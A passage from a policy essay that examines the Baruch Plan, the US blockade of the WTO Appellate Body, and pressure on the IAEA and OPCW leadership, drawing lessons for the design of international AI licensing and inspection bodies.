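One explanation for the plan's failure is that Baruch insisted on a voting rule the Soviet Union could not accept. Some evidence from the time supports this. Kihss reported in December that the veto over punishment was the only major point of divergence, and Gromyko devoted much of his final speech to it. Bechhoefer thought Moscow saw the demand as an attack on the whole postwar settlement, which rested on agreement among the great powers.

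The later negotiations suggest that the veto was not the only obstacle. In July 1946 Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In 1947 the delegates were still arguing about whether to destroy the bombs before or after controls began, and they could not agree on what "destruction" meant. Gromyko's own plan kept the veto, but the United States would have rejected it even without the veto because it required the United States to disarm first.

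The second explanation is that neither government trusted the other enough to accept any workable rules. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables from Stalin's archive to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid close attention to the Soviet position at the UN. Holloway warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet bomb program continued throughout the talks. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American bombs either. This is one man's memory from decades later, but it fits what both governments did.

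The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech. It was also demobilizing so quickly that, in Bechhoefer's judgment, Soviet acceptance of the plan by January 1947 would have left the country "naked". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They also doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

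Mistrust explains the plan's failure better than the dispute over the veto does, and it also explains much of that dispute, since the Soviet Union expected the other countries to outvote it. A compromise on the veto would still have left the disagreement over who had to disarm or open its territory first. No one ever worked under the Authority's rules, so the episode is little evidence of how well they would have worked.

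### What writers on AI have drawn from it

Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged that a government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon adopted, as official policy, a plan to hand it over to an international body. But they warn that support for such plans can be brief and cynical, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved this one. It would have needed very different circumstances to succeed, such as rough military equality between the two powers or far greater fear of an arms race. They also caution that, because this is a single case, its outcome is less useful as evidence than how people behaved along the way.

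They list several reasons why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, far more people can build and use it, and its risks are less obvious than those of nuclear weapons, which have destroyed two cities. AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear tests and supply chains. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, but there is no clear point at which better AI stops giving an advantage. However, they judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less directly opposed than in 1946 and that these countries knew more about one another.

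Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, though it admits uncertainty about which lessons matter most. The later history of nuclear control fits this, but partial measures came only after both the United States and the Soviet Union had bombs. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make this easier for them. That explanation fits the Soviet objections well but leaves out the American refusal to disarm first.

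The counterweight is probably the easiest part of the plan for a joint AI developer to copy, since the developer could place its data centers in several member countries. But it would protect members less than it would have in 1946. A government that seized a reactor would still have needed about a year to make weapons, and everyone would have seen the seizure. A trained AI model is a file, which a host government could copy without occupying the building and then run at once on chips it already had. To keep up, the other members would need their own copies and chips, and each extra copy would add another place from which the model could be stolen.

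## The World Trade Organization's appeal court and the blocking of its judges

Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over violations never took effect, but governments accepted a similar rule for trade half a century later. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995 and now has 166 members, administers agreements on tariffs, subsidies and other trade measures, and hears complaints that a member has broken them. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The WTO's founders removed that power, but they let any member block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States shut down the appeal court by blocking those appointments.

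### How a ruling becomes binding

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out the procedure. A government with a complaint first asks for talks. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, to set up a panel, normally of three people. The accused government can block the request once, but at the next meeting the body sets up the panel unless every member agrees not to. If the two sides cannot agree on the panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them.

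The panel reports on the facts and the law. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members hear the case and can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal conclusions. The Dispute Settlement Body must adopt their report within 30 days unless it decides by consensus not to. Consensus means that no member present objects, so the report can be rejected only if the winner agrees. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with trade restrictions of equivalent value.

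Appellate Body members are well protected while in office. They may not be affiliated with any government, they are paid from the common WTO budget, and their individual opinions are anonymous. They draw up their own working procedures, and the Dispute Settlement Understanding gives governments no way to dismiss one mid-term. But a term lasts only four years and is renewable once. Both appointment and reappointment need an ordinary consensus. The Understanding requires WTO members to fill vacancies "as they arise" but provides no fallback if they fail to do so.

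| Decision | What happens if one government objects |
|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | The panel goes ahead at the second meeting |
| Choosing the panelists | The director-general chooses them if either side asks |
| Adopting a ruling | The ruling takes effect |
| Appointing or reappointing an Appellate Body member | The seat stays empty |

A government with a good case could get a binding ruling without winning any votes, and no government could block the ruling. But any government could block the appointment of a judge, though none could dictate who was appointed.

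### From one objection to an empty bench

The United States once declined to support a second Appellate Body term for one of its own nationals, Jennifer Hillman (Kanth, 2016, *US body blow to DSU, creating systemic crisis*). In May 2016 it opposed a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea. According to the Financial Times' *US accused of undermining WTO* (2016), Washington cited the Appellate Body's decisions in four cases, three of them involving the United States, as examples of overreaching and "abstract" rulings.

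The other six sitting members wrote to the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body that the American decision threatened trust in their independence and impartiality (Kanth, *AB members challenge US over Chang reappointment*). The thirteen living former members of the WTO Appellate Body (2016) also expressed "some concern" in a letter, but accepted that reappointment was a political decision for governments alone. In June, fifteen WTO members protested in a joint statement. Reportedly, no government spoke up for the United States (Raja, 2016, *WTO Members scold an isolated US over AB veto*).

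Law360's *US Is Correct In Blocking WTO Appellate Body Appointment* (2016) defends the United States' block, pointing out that reappointment needs consensus and is not a right. This is legally correct, but it does not address the sitting members' worry. Individual opinions are anonymous, but each report names the three people who heard the appeal, so a government can hold an unwelcome ruling against all of them. After 2016, members hoping for a second term knew that the United States might block them over a ruling.

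Members agreed on two new appointments later that year. In August 2017, with two seats empty and a third about to become vacant, the United States seemed to be refusing to fill any of them until members had discussed its wider complaints, according to *Appellate Body Appointments* (2017), a post on a trade-law blog. In February 2018, 36 members, counting the European Union as one, proposed to start filling the seats. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) refused in its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018). That August the United States also opposed a second term for Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing of Mauritius. His departure would leave three judges, the minimum for an appeal, according to Raja's *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment* (2018). Two of those three finished their terms on 10 December 2019. Since the next day, the WTO has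 no longer guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal, according to the European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

Blocking the judges also weakened panel rulings. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal against it is pending, and an appeal to a court with no judges stays pending indefinitely. A government that loses before a panel can therefore escape the ruling by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". By blocking appointments, the United States restored every losing government's power to block rulings, which the founders had taken away. The United States has used this power itself. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that it appealed a panel ruling on its tax credits in February 2026, around the time it blocked new appointments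 for the 95th time.

### Did the court exceed its powers?

The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accuses the Appellate Body of breaking its own rules and of inventing obligations that governments never accepted. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. The report also objects on democratic grounds to new rules made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without Congress's approval.

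One of its examples is zeroing, a way of calculating dumping. A company dumps a product when it exports it for less than the normal price, often the price in its home market. An importing country whose industry suffers may charge a duty of up to the difference. Suppose a company sells a tool for $100 at home and exports one for $80 and another for $120. Officials who average the two export prices find no dumping. Under zeroing, they count $20 of dumping on the first export and zero on the second, which gives $20 of dumping on $200 of exports and allows a duty of up to 10%.

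The Appellate Body prohibited zeroing. USTR replies that no text bans it, that the Appellate Body kept changing its reasons, and that the dumping agreement requires adjudicators to accept any permissible reading a government adopts, even if they prefer another. It also argues that averaging hides real dumping and leaves injured industries with too little relief. An exporter would object to zeroing because it can find dumping by a company whose average export price is no lower than its price at home.

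The other example concerns subsidies, which WTO rules restrict when they come from a government "or any public body". The Appellate Body decided that an organization is a public body only if it has or exercises governmental authority. The United States thinks government control is enough. A state-owned mill might sell cheap steel to pipe makers, and an importing country might want to charge a duty on the pipes. Under the American reading, the importing country would only have to show that the government controls the mill. Under the Appellate Body's reading, it would also have to show that the mill exercises governmental authority. USTR argues that this favors economies dominated by state companies, and cites a dissenting opinion in a later appeal that comes close to its view.

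The United States' complaints about procedure are easier to check. The Dispute Settlement Understanding says that "in no case" may an appeal take longer than 90 days, but since 2011 the Appellate Body had routinely taken longer, sometimes more than a year. It had also let members finish their cases after their terms ended, and had told panels to follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to.

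Other governments, scholars and Appellate Body members have defended the body's work. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists their main arguments: the body lacked resources, the agreements are often vague, and interpreting a treaty always leaves some latitude. A trade-law blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) is much harsher. It calls the American report "sophomoric" and says the chronic rule-breaker is the United States, which has lost more cases than any other country. Hillman told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the system lost its balance because dispute settlement was strong while the WTO's other functions were weak. Three former heads of the trade system had already warned in 2001 of "excessive resort to litigation as a substitute for negotiation". When governments cannot agree on new rules,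 the body that settles their disputes has to decide how the old rules apply to cases nobody foresaw.

The evidence of overreach is strongest on procedure. The 90-day limit is plain, and USTR reports that several other members agreed that appeals must meet it and that rulings do not create binding precedent. On zeroing and public bodies, the text is unclear, so it is harder to tell whether the court overreached or gave a legitimate answer that the United States disliked. The American record of defeats does not settle the question either. Members had brought 155 cases against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, and by some counts up to 90% of those pursued led to a finding against it. But governments choose which complaints to pursue, so most defendants would probably lose most of the time, and the figures would look much the same whether the court was biased or the United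 States often broke the rules.

At first, the United States was probably both pressing a real complaint about a court that nobody could correct and punishing individual judges for rulings it disliked. The case for seeing the blockade as a check has weakened since 2019, because an empty court cannot exceed its powers. The blockade could still be a way to bargain for reform, but the paper the United States circulated on the subject in 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In April 2026 the United States was asking members to reflect on whether a reformed system was possible at all (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). The American appeal into the void makes it even harder to see the blockade as only a restraint on the court.

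However, the United States could only stop the Appellate Body from ruling, not make it accept zeroing, so this was not full capture.

### Why the whole court had to stop

Members had few ways to correct an individual ruling. They could reject it only if the winning government consented. They could adopt their own interpretation of a WTO agreement by a three-quarters majority, but WTO members rarely vote, and governments that gained from a ruling had no reason to help reverse it. Members also could not dismiss the judges, who faced no penalty for missing the deadline to decide appeals.

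The United States tried to attach a penalty to missing the 90-day deadline. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the September 30, 2019, DSB Meeting* (2019), it argued that a report issued after 90 days was not an "Appellate Body report" under the Dispute Settlement Understanding and so no longer qualified for automatic adoption. Neither side objected to the ruling in that case, so the United States joined a consensus to adopt it. Under the American reading, members could have penalized one late report without affecting others. But the losing side could have blocked any late report, which would have given it a reason to drag out the appeal.

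Members could still block appointments, but they could not use this power against a particular ruling. Each refusal also weakened the court for governments that had no complaint about it. Appeals stopped only three and a half years after the objection to Chang. Members of an AI licensing authority could not rely on blocking appointments to stop the release of a dangerous model the following week. They would need a way to suspend a single decision quickly, for example by a vote of a large minority that triggered an independent review within a few days.

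### The interim appeal arrangement

The Understanding allows two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. According to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, sixteen members used this provision in March 2020 to set up a substitute appeal court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised one another to take appeals to arbitrators instead of filing them with the blocked court, which could not hear them.

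When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement reached 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The members include the European Union, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil, but not the United States. The arbitrators for each appeal are drawn at random from a pool of ten. When the pool was renewed in June 2025, a random draw picked five of the ten for replacement, and the participants filled the places by consensus, reappointing one of the five, according to *MPIA Update* (2025). The draw kept governments from choosing whose place came up, but one participant could probably still hold up a replacement by withholding consensus.

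Few cases have reached the interim appeal arrangement. Pauwelyn (2023) wrote *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* after its first award, and a note by the law firm International Arbitration Attorney covers the second, on China's enforcement of intellectual property. Low use is not necessarily a failure, since a government that cannot escape a ruling by appealing may prefer to settle or comply. The more serious limit is that the arrangement binds only those who join, so it protects Japan in a dispute with China but not in one with the United States, which has not joined.

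Talks on restoring the original court have made little progress. Members missed the 2024 deadline set by ministers, and a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced nothing of substance. Kanth reports in *WTO* (2026) that the choice of Brazil's envoy to chair the Dispute Settlement Body that April raised hopes. But in October the United States objected even to the chair summarizing members' views from informal sessions, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

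On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the court's empty seats, and the United States refused again. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the American argument that breaches had become systemic, with 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, and that the court should not operate fully while reform talks continued. Colombia replied that the talks did not excuse members from their duty to fill vacancies. At the same meeting the United States used the one objection it is allowed to delay a panel on its duties against Brazil. Brazil can have its panel at the next meeting, but if it wins, the United States can appeal to the court, which has no judges to hear the case.

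### Keeping vacancies from disabling a body

Several rules might have kept the court working, but the WTO can hardly adopt them now because changing the Understanding requires consensus, and therefore American consent. A new body would have to write such rules into its charter at the start, when a powerful state can still refuse to join. The veto over appointments may have helped persuade the United States to accept the automatic adoption of rulings, much like the bargain Stone describes at the IMF.

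With automatic reappointment, a member who wanted a second term would get one unless governments agreed otherwise. This would have removed the threat Chang's colleagues faced, but it would have delayed the shutdown by only a few months. Chang and Servansing would still have been in office in December 2019 and, with the one remaining member, would have made up the minimum of three until Chang's second term ended in May 2020. A single longer term would also remove the threat.

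Caretaker terms would do more, because judges would stay in office until governments had chosen their successors. The Appellate Body had a limited version in Rule 15, which let departing judges finish cases they had begun. USTR objected that only governments could extend a term, and that former judges who received a monthly stipend and a daily fee until a case ended had a financial reason to prolong it. A charter could meet both objections by authorizing the practice and paying a fixed amount. But if caretakers could stay indefinitely, any government that liked the current judges could keep them by blocking their successors. A limit of a year or two would reduce that temptation, but a government determined to disable the court would know how long it had to block appointments.

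Governments could instead fill vacancies by supermajority if they failed to reach consensus within a fixed period. With 166 members, two thirds is 111 and three quarters is 125, so the 132 sponsors of Colombia's proposal could have filled every seat under either rule, but not under an 85% rule, which would need 142. A two-thirds rule would still let members restrain a court they distrusted, but it would take 56 of them to block an appointment, and a refusal by 56 governments would be much better evidence of overreach than a refusal by one. However, the largest economies might not accept judges chosen over their objections. Weighting votes by trade would reassure them but make vacancies harder to fill, since even the 62 members of the interim arrangement would fall short of two thirds of the weighted vote.

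When the parties to a WTO dispute deadlock over who should sit on the panel, the director-general can choose the panelists. Extending this power to the Appellate Body would fill its seats, but it would also make the choice of director-general more contentious, and members make that choice by consensus too.

A different approach is to reduce what a government gains by blocking appointments. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final. If a panel's ruling took effect whenever the appeal court could not sit, a government that blocked appointments would lose its own right of appeal and would still have to comply. The drawback is that a panel's mistakes could not be corrected on appeal.

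An AI licensing authority would face the same choice. If companies could release their models while appeals were pending, a company refused a licence for a dangerous model could release it anyway by appealing to a tribunal with no judges. Keeping refusals in force during appeals would be safer, but a state with influence over the authority's staff could then block appointments to the tribunal and leave its rivals' companies with nowhere to appeal. The authority would therefore also need to appoint judges by supermajority or let them serve until they are replaced.

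## The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

An inspectorate needs to enter places that governments would often rather keep closed, which gives members leverage they do not have over a court. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones. Proposals for inspecting AI laboratories and data centers often use one of these bodies as a model, as Belfield's "IAEA for AI" does. Unlike the authority planned in 1946, neither body owns the plants it inspects. In the early 2000s the United States tried to remove the directors-general of both bodies but succeeded only at the OPCW.

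### How the IAEA is governed

Under the IAEA's Statute, a Board of Governors runs the agency between annual meetings of the General Conference, where every member has one vote. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. Designated members hold 13 of the Board's 35 seats. The Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, 20 of them by regional quotas. Designated members serve for one year and can be designated again every year, while a member elected under a regional quota has to wait before it can run again for the same kind of seat. The leading nuclear states can therefore stay on the Board indefinitely, and they help decide which states count as most advanced.

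Board members with a lasting seat have no veto. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, so abstentions do not count. If all 35 members vote, 18 can pass an ordinary decision. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so 12 can block it.

The Board appoints the director-general for four years, with the Conference's approval. The Statute sets no limit on the number of terms and contains no procedure for dismissal, though it places the director-general under the Board's authority and control. The director-general and staff may not seek or receive instructions from outside the agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. The Conference can suspend the rights of a member that breaks this promise, but only for persistent violations, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote.

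Members pay for administration and inspections through assessed contributions, on a scale guided by UN principles. TRT World Research Centre's *The Watchdog on a Leash*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, puts the American share of the agency's funding at 25–30%. Paying more brings no extra votes, so the paper goes too far in concluding that this share gives the United States direct control over what the agency can do. But a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions, so the United States could withhold about a quarter of the budget for most of two years and keep voting. In practice, the rule has stopped countries with less money from voting. Paraguay and Venezuela missed a crucial vote on Iran in June 2025 because they had not paid enough.

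IAEA members can amend the agency's Statute without every great power's consent, but they rarely manage it. Two thirds of the Conference must vote for an amendment, and then two thirds of all members must accept it. According to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, the Conference voted in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 seats. Twenty-five years later, too few governments had accepted the change for it to take effect.

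### Iraq and ElBaradei's third term

In early 2003 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of reviving its nuclear weapons program. In March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general since 1997, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began within two weeks, and later searches found no revived program.

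The secretariat had reached a conclusion its largest contributor strongly disliked, and no member could make it change the text. The rules on staff independence therefore worked, but Washington still did not believe the finding. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defense institute, recalls that the agency had failed to discover the full extent of Iraq's program in the 1980s. That failure had damaged its standing in Washington, where political interests also favored an invasion.

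ElBaradei's second term ended in 2005, and the Bush administration opposed a third. Its stated reason was that heads of international organizations should serve no more than two terms, but it was also unhappy with his record on Iraq and his cautious approach to Iran. No rival candidate came forward. In June 2005 the United States dropped its opposition, and the Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus.

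One government's objection is enough to keep a judge's seat empty at the WTO, while the IAEA Board chooses a director-general by a two-thirds vote. The United States would therefore have needed eleven partners to block ElBaradei if every member had voted. It did not find them, though it had replaced the chair of the UN's climate panel three years earlier. Still, the renewable term gave Washington a chance to try, and a director more anxious to stay might have softened the reports on Iraq. The United States may have had more success at the next vacancy. TRT World Research Centre writes that people commonly regard American backing as decisive in the 2009 election of Yukiya Amano of Japan, though the centre is a strong critic of American influence on the agency.

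### The finding against Iran

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. Inspectors had asked for years about uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. In a resolution adopted on 12 June, the IAEA (2025) accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of repeatedly failing to give technically credible explanations. The Board found Iran in "non-compliance" by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

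Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment facility at Esfahan the day the bombing began, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). In July, Iran put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Any inspection now needs the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to Reuters' *Iran enacts law suspending cooperation with IAEA* (2025). Iran accused the agency of siding with the West and giving Israel a justification for the attack. It also complained that the agency had not condemned the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), although RUSI notes that the director-general, Rafael Grossi, had repeatedly condemned them.

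RUSI accepts part of Iran's complaint about the Board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had introduced the resolution, and an earlier Board resolution had requested the report it relied on. But RUSI finds the accusation against the staff unconvincing, because they had raised the same concerns under several directors-general. The staff's report did not declare Iran non-compliant, and it stated that the agency had "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme", which a secretariat taking orders from Washington would probably have left out. The vote was political, but the four sponsors had hardly captured the Board, since they could pass the resolution only by persuading fifteen other governments.

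The Board has passed three more resolutions since then, with growing support.

| Date | Main demand or decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must comply fully with its inspection agreement | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
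| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

China and Russia opposed all four. The June 2026 figures come from Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026), and the September figures come from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that in practice this took fifteen months and another resolution. The sponsors could therefore hold back the referral for use in diplomacy. A similar report in 2006 led the Council to order Iran to halt some nuclear work, and to impose sanctions when it did not. This time China and Russia, which joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", would probably veto any penalty. The Council met in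 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because of those vetoes. The IAEA can find a violation because no member of its Board has a veto, but enforcement still depends on the Security Council, where the permanent members do.

Iran could stop the inspections without a vote because it controls the sites. In November 2025 it formally ended an agreement made in Cairo two months earlier on how inspections would resume, blaming the Board's latest resolution. According to the agency, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. A new war began in February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. They did not resume at the bombed sites.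 In September President Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and its ambassador called safe access "materially impossible". The four Western governments replied in November that Grossi saw no technical obstacle.

In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to its uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The agency had put the stock at 440.9 kilograms. Grossi had warned that this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

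The attacks may also discourage other governments from opening their sites to inspectors. RUSI warns that states may conclude that transparency helps an enemy choose targets, a fear the Soviet government expressed in 1946. Israel cited its own intelligence as its reason for attacking, so the IAEA's report may have made little difference to the decision. But a government considering AI inspections would have the same fear. An inspector's report would probably describe where a country keeps its chips and how well it protects its models, and a rival could use this information to plan a theft or an attack. RUSI raises the possibility of special legal protection for inspected nuclear sites, but notes that this would restrict the use of force against an imminent threat.

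### Intelligence from member states

Inspectors can visit only places they know about. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility*, says that since the early 1990s the IAEA has relied less exclusively on its own visits and more on information from others. Most of this information is public, but some comes from governments' intelligence services.

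The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes information supplied by states and organizations as a "very small part" of what the agency has, and explains that staff validate it and compare it with other evidence. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, counters that such information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance. Both statements could be true, because a single tip is a small share of the agency's information but can determine which country inspectors investigate for the next ten years.

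In 2011 Amano, by then the IAEA's director-general, suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons, relying partly on member states' intelligence. Russia objected. Its diplomats had already been using the phrase "intelligence-driven" for several years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Amano answered that the agency "does not take any information at face value" (quoted by Crisis Group). Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed by Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, says this is difficult because the state that supplies the intelligence often insists on anonymity and the agency cannot independently verify what it receives. He therefore thinks intelligence can justify asking questions, but that the agency needs other evidence before it does more. Iran has gone further, arguing that papers from foreign intelligence services do not oblige it to answer at all.

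The IAEA resisted bad intelligence best when it knew a country well. In a training interview by PNNL, an American national laboratory, one of the officials who worked on Iraq attributes the agency's strength in 2002 to its "deep knowledge" and a coherent picture it could use to judge new claims. The agency has had no access to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025, so its ability to check other governments' claims about them is getting weaker.

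Even if every tip is true, the governments with the best satellites and spies can steer an inspectorate by choosing what to pass on. They will report their rivals and stay quiet about themselves and their friends. This would be a serious problem for an AI inspectorate, because finding a secret training run might depend on satellite images of power plants, records of chip sales or intercepted messages, and the United States and China have more of these than most other countries combined. The inspectorate could reduce its dependence by buying its own satellite images and keeping its own register of advanced chips. It would also need rules for handling tips. An article quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* urges the IAEA Board to adopt a mechanism for this quickly, warning that intelligence could otherwise compromise the agency's independence. A rule might require staff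 to show an accused state the substance of the evidence before any vote, though intelligence services might then share less.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a director-general one four-year term and one renewal. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, extending it to May 2005.

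The fullest record of what followed is *Judgment No. 2232* of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes at many international bodies. On 28 February 2002 the American representative criticized Bustani's management and asked for Bustani's resignation. When Bustani stayed, the United States took a no-confidence motion to the 41-member Executive Council on 21 March, inviting Bustani to agree to resign by the end of the month. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two thirds of all Council members, or 28, and received 17, with 5 against and 18 abstentions.

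The US State Department published its complaints on 1 April, and the United States called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, to which all members belong. The US representative accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency, destroying staff morale, being negligent and betraying members' trust. On 22 April the Conference ended Bustani's appointment with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In its decision, the Conference cited none of the specific charges, only a "lack of confidence" that it said was putting the organization in jeopardy.

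The voting rules help explain why the United States lost in March and won in April. In the Council, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference counts only members present and voting, so it ignored the 43 abstentions, and the 48 votes in favor were 87% of the 55 counted. Those 48 governments were slightly less than half of the 98 that took part. If the Conference had required two thirds of all participants, the United States would have needed 66 votes. Abstaining let a government avoid offending either Washington or Bustani's supporters, but in the Conference it also made the dismissal easier. The Council's rule, however, could have blocked the IAEA Board's resolutions on Iran. It would have required 24 votes, one more than any of them received, though some abstaining governments might then have voted in favor.

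Bustani told the tribunal that the Conference had given in to pressure, and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he remained. He also argued that the Convention gave members no power to dismiss a director-general in mid-term, and that they had given him no fair procedure for answering the charges. In later interviews he has said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war.

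The OPCW replied that some members already had doubts about Bustani's management in 2000, and accepted the renewal only because there was no other candidate and they hoped it would improve. Bustani answered that a year would have been plenty of time to find another candidate, since members found a successor within two months of dismissing him.

The tribunal did not decide which account was right or rule on the alleged threat, but it described the United States as a "major contributor" and wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to act at its insistent request. The timing fits Bustani's account of Iraq, but it also fits a government losing patience with a bad manager. The case for capture does not depend on knowing the motive. One state failed to get its way in the body that normally recommends appointments, took the question to another, and had the head of an inspectorate removed less than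 eight weeks after first asking for his resignation. Governments that doubted the charges had a strong financial reason not to oppose the removal, because a small organization would struggle to replace a major contributor's money.

### What the judgment was worth

The tribunal ruled for Bustani in 2003. The OPCW had argued that the dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, but the judges held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when an organization's highest political body takes it. They reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if members could dismiss a director-general at will. Dismissal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only after the accused had made a defense before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had received no such hearing.

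The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded Bustani the pay he was due until May 2005, less any severance already received, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages and planned to donate it to the OPCW's work in developing countries. The tribunal did not order reinstatement because he had not asked for it.

Reinstatement would probably not have worked. The tribunal delivered its judgment in July 2003, almost fifteen months after the vote, when another director-general was in office and the invasion of Iraq was over. A director-general also needs governments' money and cooperation, and a court cannot make the 48 governments that voted for the dismissal work with the person they dismissed. *Casenote*, an article on the case, makes the related point that the head of an international organization has a dual position and is more than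 an employee.

Compensation protects directors personally, because someone who expects to receive the rest of a salary can resist a threat with less fear of financial ruin. It does much less to protect the office, since a powerful state can still remove the director and may consider three years' pay a small expense. The OPCW owed the money, so the state that pressed for the removal shared the cost with all the other members, including the seven that had voted against it. The judgment may have been more useful as a warning to other organizations, because it established that loss of confidence alone does not make a dismissal lawful.

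The judgment also weakens members' leverage over a director. Members who conclude in good faith that a director is reckless, but cannot prove grave misconduct, now have to wait for the term to end. At the OPCW that might mean a few years of bad management, but the director of an AI inspectorate could do irreversible harm within weeks by refusing to investigate a dangerous laboratory.

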